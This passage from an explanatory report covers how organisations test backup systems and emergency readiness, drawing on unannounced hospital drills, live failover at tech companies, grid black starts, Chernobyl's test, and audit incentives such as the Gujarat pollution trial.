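The pass mark was lenient about time. Emergency departments failed if the patient waited more than 30 minutes without an initial assessment, but they could still pass despite other delays, and one patient waited 57 minutes for isolation. After the drills, Foote and colleagues set future goals of 1 minute for masking and 10 minutes for isolation, based on what hospitals had managed to do. A better basis would be how quickly an infection spreads in a waiting room, since that determines how soon patients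 need to be masked and isolated.

A newer series shows how much the scenario matters. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 drills between January and June 2026, mostly in New York City. This time the patient had a fever, a cough and a pink eye, and had not travelled but had recently tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park, which suggested bird flu.

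Staff asked about travel in 80% of these drills but about contact with sick or dead birds or other animals in only 10% during the first assessment. They masked and isolated the patient in 60% of drills. In emergency departments alone the figure was 55%, compared with 78% in the earlier series. The two series involved different diseases and possibly many different hospitals, so the drop doesn't show that hospitals have become worse. More likely, staff had learned to ask about travel, and the new scenario made that question useless. A hospital that had practised only with returning travellers would have overestimated its readiness for bird flu.

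The 2026 drills were not a complete surprise. Before each one, the organisers gave the facility's coordinator a one-page handout about bird flu and encouraged the facility to train its staff. Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have known about the drill in advance. The results may therefore be slightly better than they would have been with no warning, which makes the 10% figure more worrying.

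Organisers of drills at primary care clinics told staff even more in advance. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes 50 drills at 41 New York clinics, each of which chose its own scenario, either a flu-like illness or measles. Staff isolated the patient in 47 of the 50 drills, a much better record than the hospitals'. Knowing the scenario may have helped, but clinics are also quieter than emergency departments and the evaluators used different definitions, so the comparison cannot show how much it helped.

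None of these three projects included announced drills for comparison. They provide good evidence of what staff did when they believed a patient was real, but measuring how much better the same staff would have done with a week's notice would require an experiment.

### A trial in which surprise made no difference

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. Inspectors visited 11 hospitals on the expected date and the other 12 about three months early. They worked in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, and judged every hospital against the same 113 indicators of quality and safety.

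Ehlers and colleagues expected inspectors to find problems in 5% of measurements at the announced visits and 10% at the unannounced ones. The actual figures were 3.5% and 4.0%. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. They also found no significant difference in the six safety standards they could analyse separately.

There are several possible reasons:

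- Hospitals had little to gain from preparing. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or use them in decisions about accreditation. Managers who knew the date may simply have done nothing, in which case both groups received what was effectively a surprise visit. Ehlers and colleagues considered this possibility but found no proof of it.
- Danish hospitals may really have been in good order every day. With compliance at about 96% in both groups, there was little for preparation to improve.
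- The standards may have been hard to improve quickly. A manager can tidy a ward in a week but cannot create two years of missing records, at least not honestly.
- The hospitals in the surprise group knew that inspectors were coming eventually, and some may have started to prepare.

The result is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer problems at unannounced visits to 2.5 points more. Announced visits found problems in only 3.5% of measurements, so the result is consistent with unannounced visits finding about 70% more problems.

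The true margin may be wider. Measurements from one hospital tend to resemble each other, so 700 measurements from one hospital provide less information than 700 from different hospitals. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the total number of measurements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of measurements per hospital and ρ (rho) is how closely they resemble each other, usually from 0 to 1. The result is the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative.

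Ehlers and colleagues planned for a ρ of 0.01 but observed 0.11. With an average of 704 measurements per hospital, the formula gives about 8 for the planned value and 78 for the observed one. The trial's 16,202 measurements were therefore equivalent to about 200 independent ones, compared with about 2,000 under the planned value. The published margin allows for the resemblance between measurements from the same hospital by recalculating the result with different random selections of hospitals, but 22 of the 100 recalculations produced no result.

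The trial is good evidence that surprise does not always expose a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about inspections with serious consequences, where managers have a strong incentive to prepare. An earlier Australian pilot study, which Ehlers and colleagues describe as the only previous empirical comparison, suggested that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice.

### When staff know that inspectors are in the building

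Once inspectors introduce themselves at an unannounced inspection, staff may work more carefully than usual. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, looked for this effect at 1,984 US hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared older and disabled patients on Medicare, a public insurance programme, who were admitted during a week of Joint Commission inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

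Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points. That would mean about 290 fewer deaths among the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

The hospitals did not know the date, so they could not have arranged for healthier patients or better staff that week. Patient numbers and reasons for admission were also similar to those in other weeks. The most natural explanation is that people did their jobs differently while inspectors were watching. But the margin of error for the overall result runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Barnett and colleagues also found no significant change in the more specific outcomes they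 checked, such as a common hospital infection and deaths after cardiac arrest. Harvard Medical School, where they worked, noted that further analysis was needed to establish which changes in behaviour caused the fall in deaths.

If the effect is real, a hospital performs slightly better than usual even during an unannounced inspection. Mystery patients avoid this problem because staff do not know that anyone is watching. The effect matters a great deal for fallbacks that depend on people's attention, such as nurses who must notice a rash or clerks who must process claims by hand, but hardly at all for equipment such as a diesel engine, which runs the same whether or not an inspector is present.

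### Cost, safety and the deception of staff

An unannounced drill may take staff away from patients during a busy evening, which organisers of an announced test can avoid by choosing a quiet morning. The fallback is also most likely to fail on busy evenings, so organisers should record how many patients and staff were present. Foote and colleagues did not record this, so they could not tell whether a hospital failed because its procedures were poor or because it was unusually crowded.

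The usual safeguard is to tell a few people about the drill in advance. In the clinic drills, a controller posing as a friend or relative came with the actor. If no one had seen the patient after 15 minutes, a staff member who knew about the drill would ask colleagues to call the patient. The visits ended when the medical evaluation began, so the actors never received treatment. In a drill on a ship or a power supply, a similar insider needs the authority to stop the drill at once if a real emergency occurs.

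Each extra person told about the drill in advance makes a leak more likely. Organisers can reduce the damage from a leak by asking staff privately afterwards whether and when they suspected a drill, then checking whether those who did performed better than the rest.

The amount of deception differs greatly between tests. Transportation Command did not have to lie to any ship's crew, because the order to sail was genuine and only its date was secret. The Danish organisers went further and let hospitals believe inspectors would come on a later date. Mystery patients deceive staff directly, since a nurse tries to help someone who is not ill.

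Asking for consent well in advance removes much of the objection. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, used actors posing as patients to assess doctors and other providers in New Jersey who had volunteered. Of the 64 providers, 59 agreed. People who have agreed to receive a false patient at some point in the next year can still be surprised when one arrives. Employers could include similar drills in staff contracts, though consent means less when people could lose their jobs for refusing.

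Staff often seem to accept unannounced inspections and drills. The Danish inspectors received positive feedback from hospitals they had visited unannounced, and saw no sign that these visits caused more inconvenience than announced ones. About 95% of participants in the New York clinic drills said the experience had prepared them better, although these participants appear to have included members of the drill team.

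They may also overrate the training. Ali and Williams found no significant improvement in speed or quality among 13 clinic networks that took part more than once. The study was too small to detect modest gains, and organisers tried to choose a different clinic from each network every time, so the staff tested in a later round had often not taken part in the earlier one. Networks that want to benefit from a drill need to share the findings with their other clinics.

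Some scenarios are too frightening for full secrecy. If staff believe a gunman is in the building, they may injure themselves trying to escape, or call armed police. Organisers can instead keep the date of the drill secret but announce that it is an exercise as soon as it begins. They will learn less about how people behave when afraid, but they can still find out whether the alarm works, whether the doors lock and how many people on that shift know where to go.

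## What happens when a working service is deliberately switched to its backup?

In a live failover test, operators take the ordinary service offline so that the backup has to serve real customers. In most drills, the ordinary service keeps running. Some large internet companies now run live failover tests routinely. US stock exchanges and their main members jointly run a weaker version of the test at least once a year. Electricity grid operators cannot test a full restart, because they would first have to black out a country.

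### A failover test, step by step

Suppose a hospital group takes bookings through a website that runs in a northern data centre, with a backup in the south. A careful test has eight steps:

1. Define normal performance. On a weekday morning the website completes about 200 bookings a minute, and 0.1% of attempts fail. The group also sets its minimum service level: the backup must take over within 30 minutes, complete at least 180 bookings a minute and fail on fewer than 1% of attempts.
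2. Predict the result. Engineers write down what they expect to see, because people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected whatever happened.
3. Limit who can be harmed. Operators move 1% of patients first, then 10%, then everyone. Urgent referrals stay on a separate telephone line.
4. Fix a stopping rule. If more than 2% of bookings fail for three minutes in a row, the person in charge switches back without asking anyone's permission.
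5. Switch.
6. Run long enough for slow faults to appear. Here that means overnight and through the next morning's peak.
7. Switch back. The newest bookings now exist only in the south, so engineers must copy them north before they move the patients.
8. Record the gap between prediction and result.

The last step might produce a table like this:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to move everyone | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
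| Failed bookings in the first hour | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Bookings per minute at the morning peak | 200 | 195 |
| Appointment reminders sent overnight | All | None |
| Time to switch back | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

The backup met its minimum service level, which is enough for a pass, but the gaps the test exposed are more useful than that result. No reminders went out because the telephone company accepted messages only from the northern data centre, a fault that a one-hour test would have missed. The switch also took 26 minutes instead of 10, which was fast enough this time but shows that the engineers have misunderstood something about their own system.

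### Companies that switch over routinely

Netflix depends on computers it rents from Amazon in several regions. On Christmas Eve 2012, a handful of the hundreds of devices that passed viewers' requests to those computers failed. Whole groups of televisions and players relied on particular devices, according to TechZone360's *Netflix Boosts Resiliency Against Outages with New Cloud Approach* (2013), which also gives the number that failed. Netflix responded by building a way to send viewers' requests through another region.

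In the conference talk *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat*, Ramanujam defines a failover as moving all of Netflix's traffic out of one region and into another. Engineers judge whether it is working by how many viewers successfully start a video each second. Originally, adding computers in the receiving regions took about 35 minutes, and moving the traffic took another 10. An article with the same title explains that Netflix was already paying for spare capacity in all three of its regions. Engineers cut the delay by keeping some of the spare computers running and ready to join. They could not use all of them because a few teams were running other jobs on them.

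The spare capacity each region needs depends on the number of regions. If *N* equal regions share the work evenly and any one may fail, the other *N* − 1 must be able to carry everything, so each can use at most (*N* − 1)/*N* of its capacity at the busiest time. Half of each region must stay free if there are two, a third if there are three, and a quarter if there are four. *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* (Lynch, 2025) reports that Netflix had four active regions by 2025 and could move all or part of a region's traffic.

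Frequent practice also changed how staff felt about the procedure. Blohowiak (2018), in *Availability, Latency, and Cost*, recalls that a failover used to involve vice-presidents and now usually ends with a short email saying all is well. By then, much of the fallback was no longer dormant because every region served viewers every day. Only each region's ability to carry a second region's load still needed testing.

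A backup that has not been handling traffic can perform poorly even when it is switched on and correctly set up. LaunchDarkly, which sells a service for turning software features on and off, runs in several regions. Sthanikam (2026) explains in *Global Resilience in 3 Steps* that each region kept quick-access copies only of data that customers there had requested. If traffic suddenly moved in from elsewhere, the region had no copies ready and had to fetch everything from slower systems. This became a problem during a disruption at one of Amazon's regions in October 2025, and LaunchDarkly has since added a store of copies that every region can use. A test with 1% of customers might have missed this problem, because the slower systems could probably have handled so few requests.

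How operators take the first site offline also matters. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* describes tests at Dropbox, which stores customers' files. In 2015 its engineers first moved the records that describe those files from San Jose to a second site, intending this as a one-off exercise on the way to making both sites active. In a planned move like that one, the old site is healthy and can help with the handover. Unplugging a data centre removes that help, so it is a better test of a sudden loss.

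Google tests people as well as machines. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes an annual, company-wide event lasting several days, in which staff break live systems on purpose and check whether the technology and the business can continue. In a blog post, a contributor to that article calls it a "week of hell" in which systems go down with little or no notice (Everything Sysadmin, *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google*, 2012).

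In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters that took out a data centre housing internal systems. Network Computing reports that some of those systems lacked adequate backups. Some engineers had arranged for theirs to move to workstations in the Mountain View offices, but these became unreachable when the simulated earthquake also disabled the system that checks users' identities. An inventory would have shown a backup in each of these cases. Even after years of inventive tests, Google still learned from real events. Krishnan said that Hurricane Sandy led the company to correct many of its assumptions.

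Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have good reason to publicise tests that went well. It shows that large live failovers are possible and that they reveal faults, but not how often they cause outages.

Real failures partly test backup capacity. On 26 January 2026, Uber moved its work out of a failed region for 17 hours. The remaining region had full capacity within about seven minutes, and 99.97% of requests succeeded, the same rate as before the failure.

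### What Facebook's drills left out

Facebook, now Meta, runs "storm" drills in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. On 4 October 2021, an outage took down far more than one region. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, reports that it lasted about six hours.

Facebook's outage began during routine maintenance. In an explanation quoted on NANOG (2021), a mailing list for network operators, Facebook said that a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network linking its data centres, had disconnected the entire backbone. Communications of the ACM traces the outage to a bug in a tool for auditing such commands. When Facebook's address servers, which tell other computers where to find its websites, could no longer reach the data centres, they withdrew the routes that led to them. The servers were still working,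 but nobody could reach them.

Engineers then found that they had lost their normal access to the data centres and many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. The separate emergency network, their fallback for repairing the main network, had also failed because it depended on the main network.

In *More details about the October 4 outage*, Facebook (2021) says the storm drills gave staff the experience to bring services back and manage the rising load. This is plausible, because restarting everything at once can overload computers and power supplies, and engineers who have brought back a whole region know how fast they can safely go. Services did return without another system-wide failure, but nobody can say how the restart would have gone without the drills. Facebook does not claim that the drills helped engineers gain access.

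Facebook also acknowledged that it had never run a drill simulating the loss of the backbone, and said it would look for ways to do so. Such a drill is hard to run on the live network because it would disconnect the tools engineers need to end it. A safer version would leave the network running but bar a small team from using the normal tools. The organisers would then record how long the team took to reach a chosen machine by the emergency route.

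### Exchanges and their members

Even if an exchange switches to its backup successfully, it can't run a market unless brokers can connect to it. As Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange first planned to close its trading floor in lower Manhattan and trade electronically. Brokers worried about their staff's safety and about relying on arrangements that many of them had not tested. US stock markets instead stayed closed on 29 and 30 October, although the exchange's computers had not failed.

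In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, adopted Regulation SCI. Its section on backup testing responds directly to the problem that Sandy exposed, though several earlier software failures also prompted the regulation. Each exchange must identify the smallest group of members it would need to maintain a fair and orderly market while running on its backup. Those members must join a test at least once every 12 months, and exchanges must coordinate their tests. The regulation also calls for backup plans that could restore trading by the next business day after a wide-scale disruption, and the most critical systems within two hours.

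The best part of the rule is the requirement to test jointly. If an exchange needs ten brokers and each has a 95% chance of connecting to the backup site, the chance that all ten connect is only about 60%, assuming their problems are independent. Ten brokers who each test alone might all report success and still disagree about which address to use or when to start. The Tokyo Stock Exchange faced this problem in 2020, when too few brokers could have joined an unrehearsed restart.

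The test is still much less demanding than Netflix's. Everyone knows the date, the industry usually holds its main joint test on a Saturday, and the orders are not real. It can show that firms can log in and exchange messages at the planned volume, but not how traders would behave on a Monday morning with real money at stake and half their colleagues unable to reach the office.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

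Large power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. After a total blackout, a few stations must therefore start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Endesa's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* describes how this works in Spain. The grid operator asks certain hydroelectric stations to start alone and divides the transmission network into small islands around them. Each island then supplies power to start bigger stations. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks and eventually join the islands together. They must match generation to demand from moment to moment, because a block of customers that would barely affect a national grid can make a small island collapse.

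Operators can test parts of the process of restarting a grid after a blackout. US reliability standards require them to test each black-start unit at least every three years by starting it without support from the grid and energising a dead section of the network. The tests do not have to show that the units can start together in bad weather with the telephones down.

Texas nearly needed its black-start units on 15 February 2021. During a severe freeze, so many power stations stopped that the grid's frequency fell dangerously low. By the grid operator's account, the grid was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from total collapse. Federal investigators later found that most of the black-start units had broken down, lost output or failed to start at some point during the storm. Frozen equipment and shortages of natural gas affected them as well as ordinary stations. An isolated start on a mild day could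 not have revealed this common-cause failure. Because the grid survived, nobody knows whether the remaining units could have restarted it.

Spain and Portugal faced a real test at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when both mainland grids lost power. It was the first total blackout in the history of Spain's peninsular system (Rouco Rodríguez, 2025, *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*). A panel of 49 experts published its final report on the blackout on 20 March 2026, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

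Spain received power from France at 12:44, within minutes of the blackout, and from Morocco at 13:04, according to the government inquiry published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. Portugal at first had no neighbour that could supply power. Its grid operator, REN, made a black start at the gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro and used it to carefully restore power to parts of Greater Porto (REN, 2025). A second station, at Castelo de Bode, also made a black start. Portugal received power from Spain at 18:36 Spanish time, six hours after the blackout.

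Portugal had its whole transmission grid back at 00:22 Spanish time, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain at about 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. These times are for substations. Power returned to customers in Spain on a different schedule. The inquiry gives both 22:30 and about 23:32 as the time when half of demand was back, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reports 99.95% by 07:00. A minimum service level for restoring a grid should therefore set targets for customers as well as substations.

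The inquiry notes that the recovery won praise in Spain and abroad for its speed. Spain's black-start units did less well. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's final report, lists failed attempts to build islands in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía. Judging by their location, these attempts involved five of the seven zones in Spain's restoration plans. Operators had to bring power to those regions from neighbouring ones. The inquiry had already found that several stations required to start alone could not do so stably, but the public version redacts the details.

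Some attempts seem to have worked for a while, or on a second try. The inquiry mentions islands that hydroelectric stations started in Galicia and in Asturias and Cantabria, and Power Peak Digest counts eight islands running in Spain by 15:30. Neighbouring grids that still had power helped a great deal. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) says that the French and Moroccan grids, which had disconnected in time to avoid collapsing, made the recovery faster. The event is good evidence that Spain can restart with France's help, but it gives some reason to worry about what would happen if France had lost power too.

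Other problems came from things that a test of a single power station leaves out:

- Telephones. Voice communications failed at some power stations and at the companies that run local networks.
- Remote controls. Some of those companies could not operate their substations from a distance, so staff had to travel to them.
- Solar panels. Operators could not control many small generators, which made it harder to keep the islands stable.

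The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, including tests of whether a station can keep an island running. According to Digital Substation, the recommendation also covers significant changes to voltage controls or protection systems. European rules already required regular tests, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported the day after the blackout, so the more important part of the recommendation is that tests be realistic. Three years is a long time for a fault to stay hidden. If a unit develops a fault every ten years on average, and only a complete test finds it, the unit will be broken about one-seventh of the time. Testing after every major change would help, because many new faults appear then.

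Portugal's regulator has taken a different approach and ordered the grid operator to contract two more black-start stations. The news agency Lusa (2026) quotes Pedro Amaral Jorge, of the country's renewable energy association, warning that more of these stations make restoration more complex because operators must synchronise them all. He has a point, but Portugal relied on two stations for the first six hours, and one failure could have left it with only one. Joint exercises would help operators manage the complexity. The panel also recommended holding these every three years and having at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public telephone networks.

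### When the test causes the accident

Testing can contribute to an accident as well as wear out a machine. On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded during a test of backup power. If the plant lost its electricity supply, its diesel generators would need up to about a minute to start powering the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was still spinning after its steam supply had stopped could power pumps in the meantime. Earlier attempts had failed.

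The plan called for the reactor to produce 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. A grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to the night shift. The operators then let the reactor's power fall to about 30 megawatts. They could raise it only to about 200, but ran the test anyway. Staff had already disconnected the emergency cooling system, and they blocked an automatic shutdown signal so that they could repeat the test if necessary.

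The reactor's design made it unstable at low power. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw in the control rods made them briefly increase the reaction instead of stopping it. Within seconds the reactor was out of control. Around 30 people died within months, and radioactive material spread across Europe. International investigators at first mainly blamed the operators, but in 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design. They also criticised the planners for treating the test as purely electrical and not properly reviewing its effects on the reactor.

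Facebook's outage also began with a check, this one of its network's capacity. Any organisation that tests a live system may misunderstand part of it, so it would be wrong to dismiss Chernobyl as the product of an unusually bad reactor. The damage such a mistake can do depends mainly on whether operators can restore normal operation.

Suppose a service has a million users and its backup has a serious fault. If operators move 1% of users to the backup and switch them back after five minutes, users lose 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 user-minutes of service. If a real failure exposes the same fault and the fix takes two hours, they lose 1,000,000 × 120 = 120 million user-minutes. Counting only lost service, the test is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.04% chance (50,000 ÷ 120 million) that such a failure would happen before anyone otherwise found the fault.

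Now suppose there is a 1% chance that operators cannot switch back and the test becomes a two-hour outage for everyone. The expected disruption from the test rises to about 1.25 million user-minutes, and the real failure has to be at least 1% likely to justify the test. Around 96% of that expected disruption comes from the chance that operators cannot switch back. They should therefore put more effort into a reliable way to switch back than into reducing the share of users in the test from 1% to 0.5%.

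The worst case is tolerable for a website, but for a nuclear reactor it is so much worse than anything the test could prevent that even a very small chance of it is too high. A bounded test differs from the one at Chernobyl in several practical ways. Its organisers cancel if the starting conditions are wrong, however long everyone has waited. They leave independent safety systems on. They try out their method of stopping the test beforehand, under the conditions in which they might need it. Someone who understands the whole system, including parts the test is not about, has the power to refuse permission.

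If organisers cannot meet those conditions, they can combine safer tests:

- A partial test moves a small share of the work to the backup. It finds wrong settings and missing permissions, but says little about whether the backup can carry the full load.
- An isolated test runs the backup at full strength, away from the live service. Engineers can connect a generator to a bank of electric heaters, or restore data onto a spare machine. At Chernobyl, engineers needed the reactor only to bring the turbine up to speed. They could have shut it down from a safe power level as the turbine began to slow, and still measured the voltage.
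- In parallel running, the normal system and the backup both do the same work, and staff compare the results while customers depend only on the normal system. A bank might calculate every account's interest on both systems for a month. This is good evidence of accuracy and endurance, but it leaves out the switch itself.

Together, these tests can cover most of what a live failover would, but they may all miss a hidden dependency on the normal system. The backup might rely on that system for passwords, data or an accurate clock, and pass every test in which the normal system is still running. Engineers can look for such dependencies by blocking all communication between the two systems during an isolated test and seeing what stops working.

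## What makes organisations report failed tests truthfully and repair what they find?

A test can expose a hidden dependency, but this helps only if the people who find it report it and somebody then removes it. Either step can fail. In the Indian state of Gujarat, when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors wrongly reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. In Britain, health officials concluded after an exercise in 2016 that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic, but many of the organisations that needed to act on this conclusion could not read it until 2020.

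Experiments provide good evidence on how to get honest reports. The evidence on repair is weaker because it comes mostly from official inquiries into cases that ended in disaster.

### When the tested organisation picks the tester

Suppose a hospital hires a firm each year to test its standby generator. The firm knows that if it fails the generator, the hospital may hire a more lenient rival next year. This can affect the result even if nobody offers a bribe. The conflict of interest is stronger if the hospital tests the generator itself, since the engineer who would have to record a failure may be the one who skipped the maintenance.

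*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of one remedy in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and waste water, and reported to the state regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

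The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
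- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of the other plants to check audits done under the old system. Those auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, most of them only just, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

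Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because Gujarat's regulator punishes serious violations. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected at least once. Honest audits would probably have achieved less under a regulator that ignored them.

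The trial cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, which seems right. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating them would achieve little if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Plants still knew when auditors were coming, so some may have cleaned up for the day.

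A hospital regulator could adopt the same system for generator tests, but the fine for lying would have to be large enough to deter it. Suppose admitting a failed test costs a hospital £10,000 in repairs and bad publicity. If inspectors repeat one test in five and always detect a false pass, a hospital that lies pays a fifth of the fine on average, so the fine must exceed £50,000 to make honesty cheaper. The regulator could also help to pay for repairs. If this halved the cost of admitting a failure, the fine could be halved too.

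Inspectors should be slow to accuse anyone over a single mismatch, because a generator that passes a test can fail one a few days later. Emissions also vary from day to day, so the pay formula in Gujarat averaged the differences across many readings.

### Countries that grade themselves

Governments have a similar conflict of interest when they rate their own readiness for epidemics in the World Health Organization's annual questionnaire. A high score makes a minister look competent, and nobody else routinely repeats the assessment.

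African countries score higher on average on the Joint External Evaluation than on the Global Health Security Index, which fits this suspicion but does not prove it. Officials take part in the external evaluation and may have inflated their scores, but the index can miss unpublished capacities, and the two assessments ask different questions. Some governments also have a reason to score themselves low, since donors use the external evaluation's results to decide which gaps to fill.

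Comparing one score with another cannot settle who is right. A better check would copy the repeat readings in Gujarat: outsiders would pick a random tenth of a country's answers and ask for a demonstration. If a government claims that it can identify a dangerous virus within two days, they could send its laboratory a harmless sample and time the reply. (Whether higher scores predict fewer deaths is a separate question.)

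### Paying for power that might not arrive

Regulators can also punish failure itself, whatever the owner reported beforehand. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for 65 million people in the eastern United States, pays suppliers in advance for promising to provide power in an emergency, and charges those that fail to deliver when it needs them. The American Public Power Association traces PJM's current rules to 2016, two years after a severe cold spell.

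The first large test was Winter Storm Elliott, on 23–25 December 2022. At one point 47,000 megawatts, or almost a quarter of PJM's capacity, was out of action. About 70% of the failures were at gas-fired plants, mostly because equipment broke down, probably from the cold. Utility Dive reported that the roughly 750 suppliers at fault faced charges of about $1.8 billion, or 83% of what they had earned from their promises that year. PJM's *WS Elliott Recommendations* (2023) acknowledged that plants had failed "despite high penalties".

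Even a large penalty for failure may be too small to make an owner protect a plant. Suppose a plant earns $10 million a year for its promise and would lose $8.3 million by failing in a severe storm. Such storms come once every five years on average, and protecting the plant against cold would cut its chance of failing in one from 30% to 5%. The protection would save the owner an average of 0.2 × 0.25 × $8.3 million, or about $415,000 a year. If it costs $1 million a year, the owner will do better without it. Over five years, an unprotected plant would collect $50 million and pay about $2.5 million in penalties on average.

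Owners can also contest their penalties, and several complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM. RTO Insider reported that one of them, Nautilus Power, wanted FERC to dismiss its penalties, arguing that PJM had not given it enough notice to buy gas. The complaint deserves consideration, since owners should know in advance how much notice to expect, but a plant that needs more notice than an emergency allows is not much use as a fallback. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Presentation* (2023) shows that settlement talks were continuing seven months after the storm, so the suppliers may have ended up paying less than $1.8 billion.

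The payments did buy some working capacity. About three-quarters was available, and PJM kept supplying its customers after asking them to use less, while some neighbouring grids had power cuts. Nobody knows how many more plants would have failed without the threat of a penalty. Still, owners could collect their payments for years before a storm showed whether they had earned them. Surprise tests on cold mornings, with a modest charge for each failure, would give owners a reason to prepare sooner. PJM has moved some way in this direction, saying in a press release about its later winter preparations that it had increased accountability for how generators report and test.

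### Four ways to make a test easier to pass

When money or reputation depends on a result, people have a reason to make the test easier. They can do this without lying, and sometimes without meaning to.

- Choose an easy scenario. The organisers of Britain's influenza exercise in 2016 set it in the seventh week of the response. Participants therefore never had to try to stop the virus spreading at the start. There is no sign that the organisers did this to flatter anyone, but it left out the task that mattered most in early 2020. Outside experts should help to write the scenario.
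- Prepare only for the test. Some organisations joined the same exercise with plans they had written in the preceding months and had not trained their staff to use. Keeping the date secret makes this harder.
- Ask for exemptions afterwards. A regulator may decide that a frozen gas supply was not the plant owner's fault. Even so, it should count the plant as unavailable when it works out how much capacity it has, because customers lose the same amount of power either way.
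- Redefine success. After Elliott, PJM planned to review how it measured the performance of customers paid to cut their demand. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) asks whether these calculations, and the bonuses based on them, reflected the real benefit to reliability. Fixing the minimum service level before the test prevents most disputes of this kind.

### Warnings that did not lead to repairs

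Organisations may report a problem honestly and still not fix it. After Hurricane Katrina devastated the US Gulf Coast in 2005, killing more than 1,800 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives complained that "lessons thought to be learned were somehow not implemented" (quoted in Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, *Here's What We Need to Do to Prevent Another Pandemic*, 2021).

In July 2004, a year before Hurricane Katrina, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent eight days working out how to respond to almost the same disaster, a slow hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The Senate's inquiry into Katrina describes the exercise in a chapter called *Hurricane Pam*, after the imaginary storm. The scenario predicted 67,000 deaths and hospital generators that failed or ran out of fuel. The organisers had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to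 write a plan instead of testing one.

To save money, the organisers dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses said other studies and plans already covered evacuation, but officials had known since 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. The organisers then postponed a follow-up session because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project.

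When the transport session finally took place in late July 2005, participants agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in position 50 hours before a storm hit. They judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. The city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the transport, and FEMA received the draft transport plan two days before Katrina arrived.

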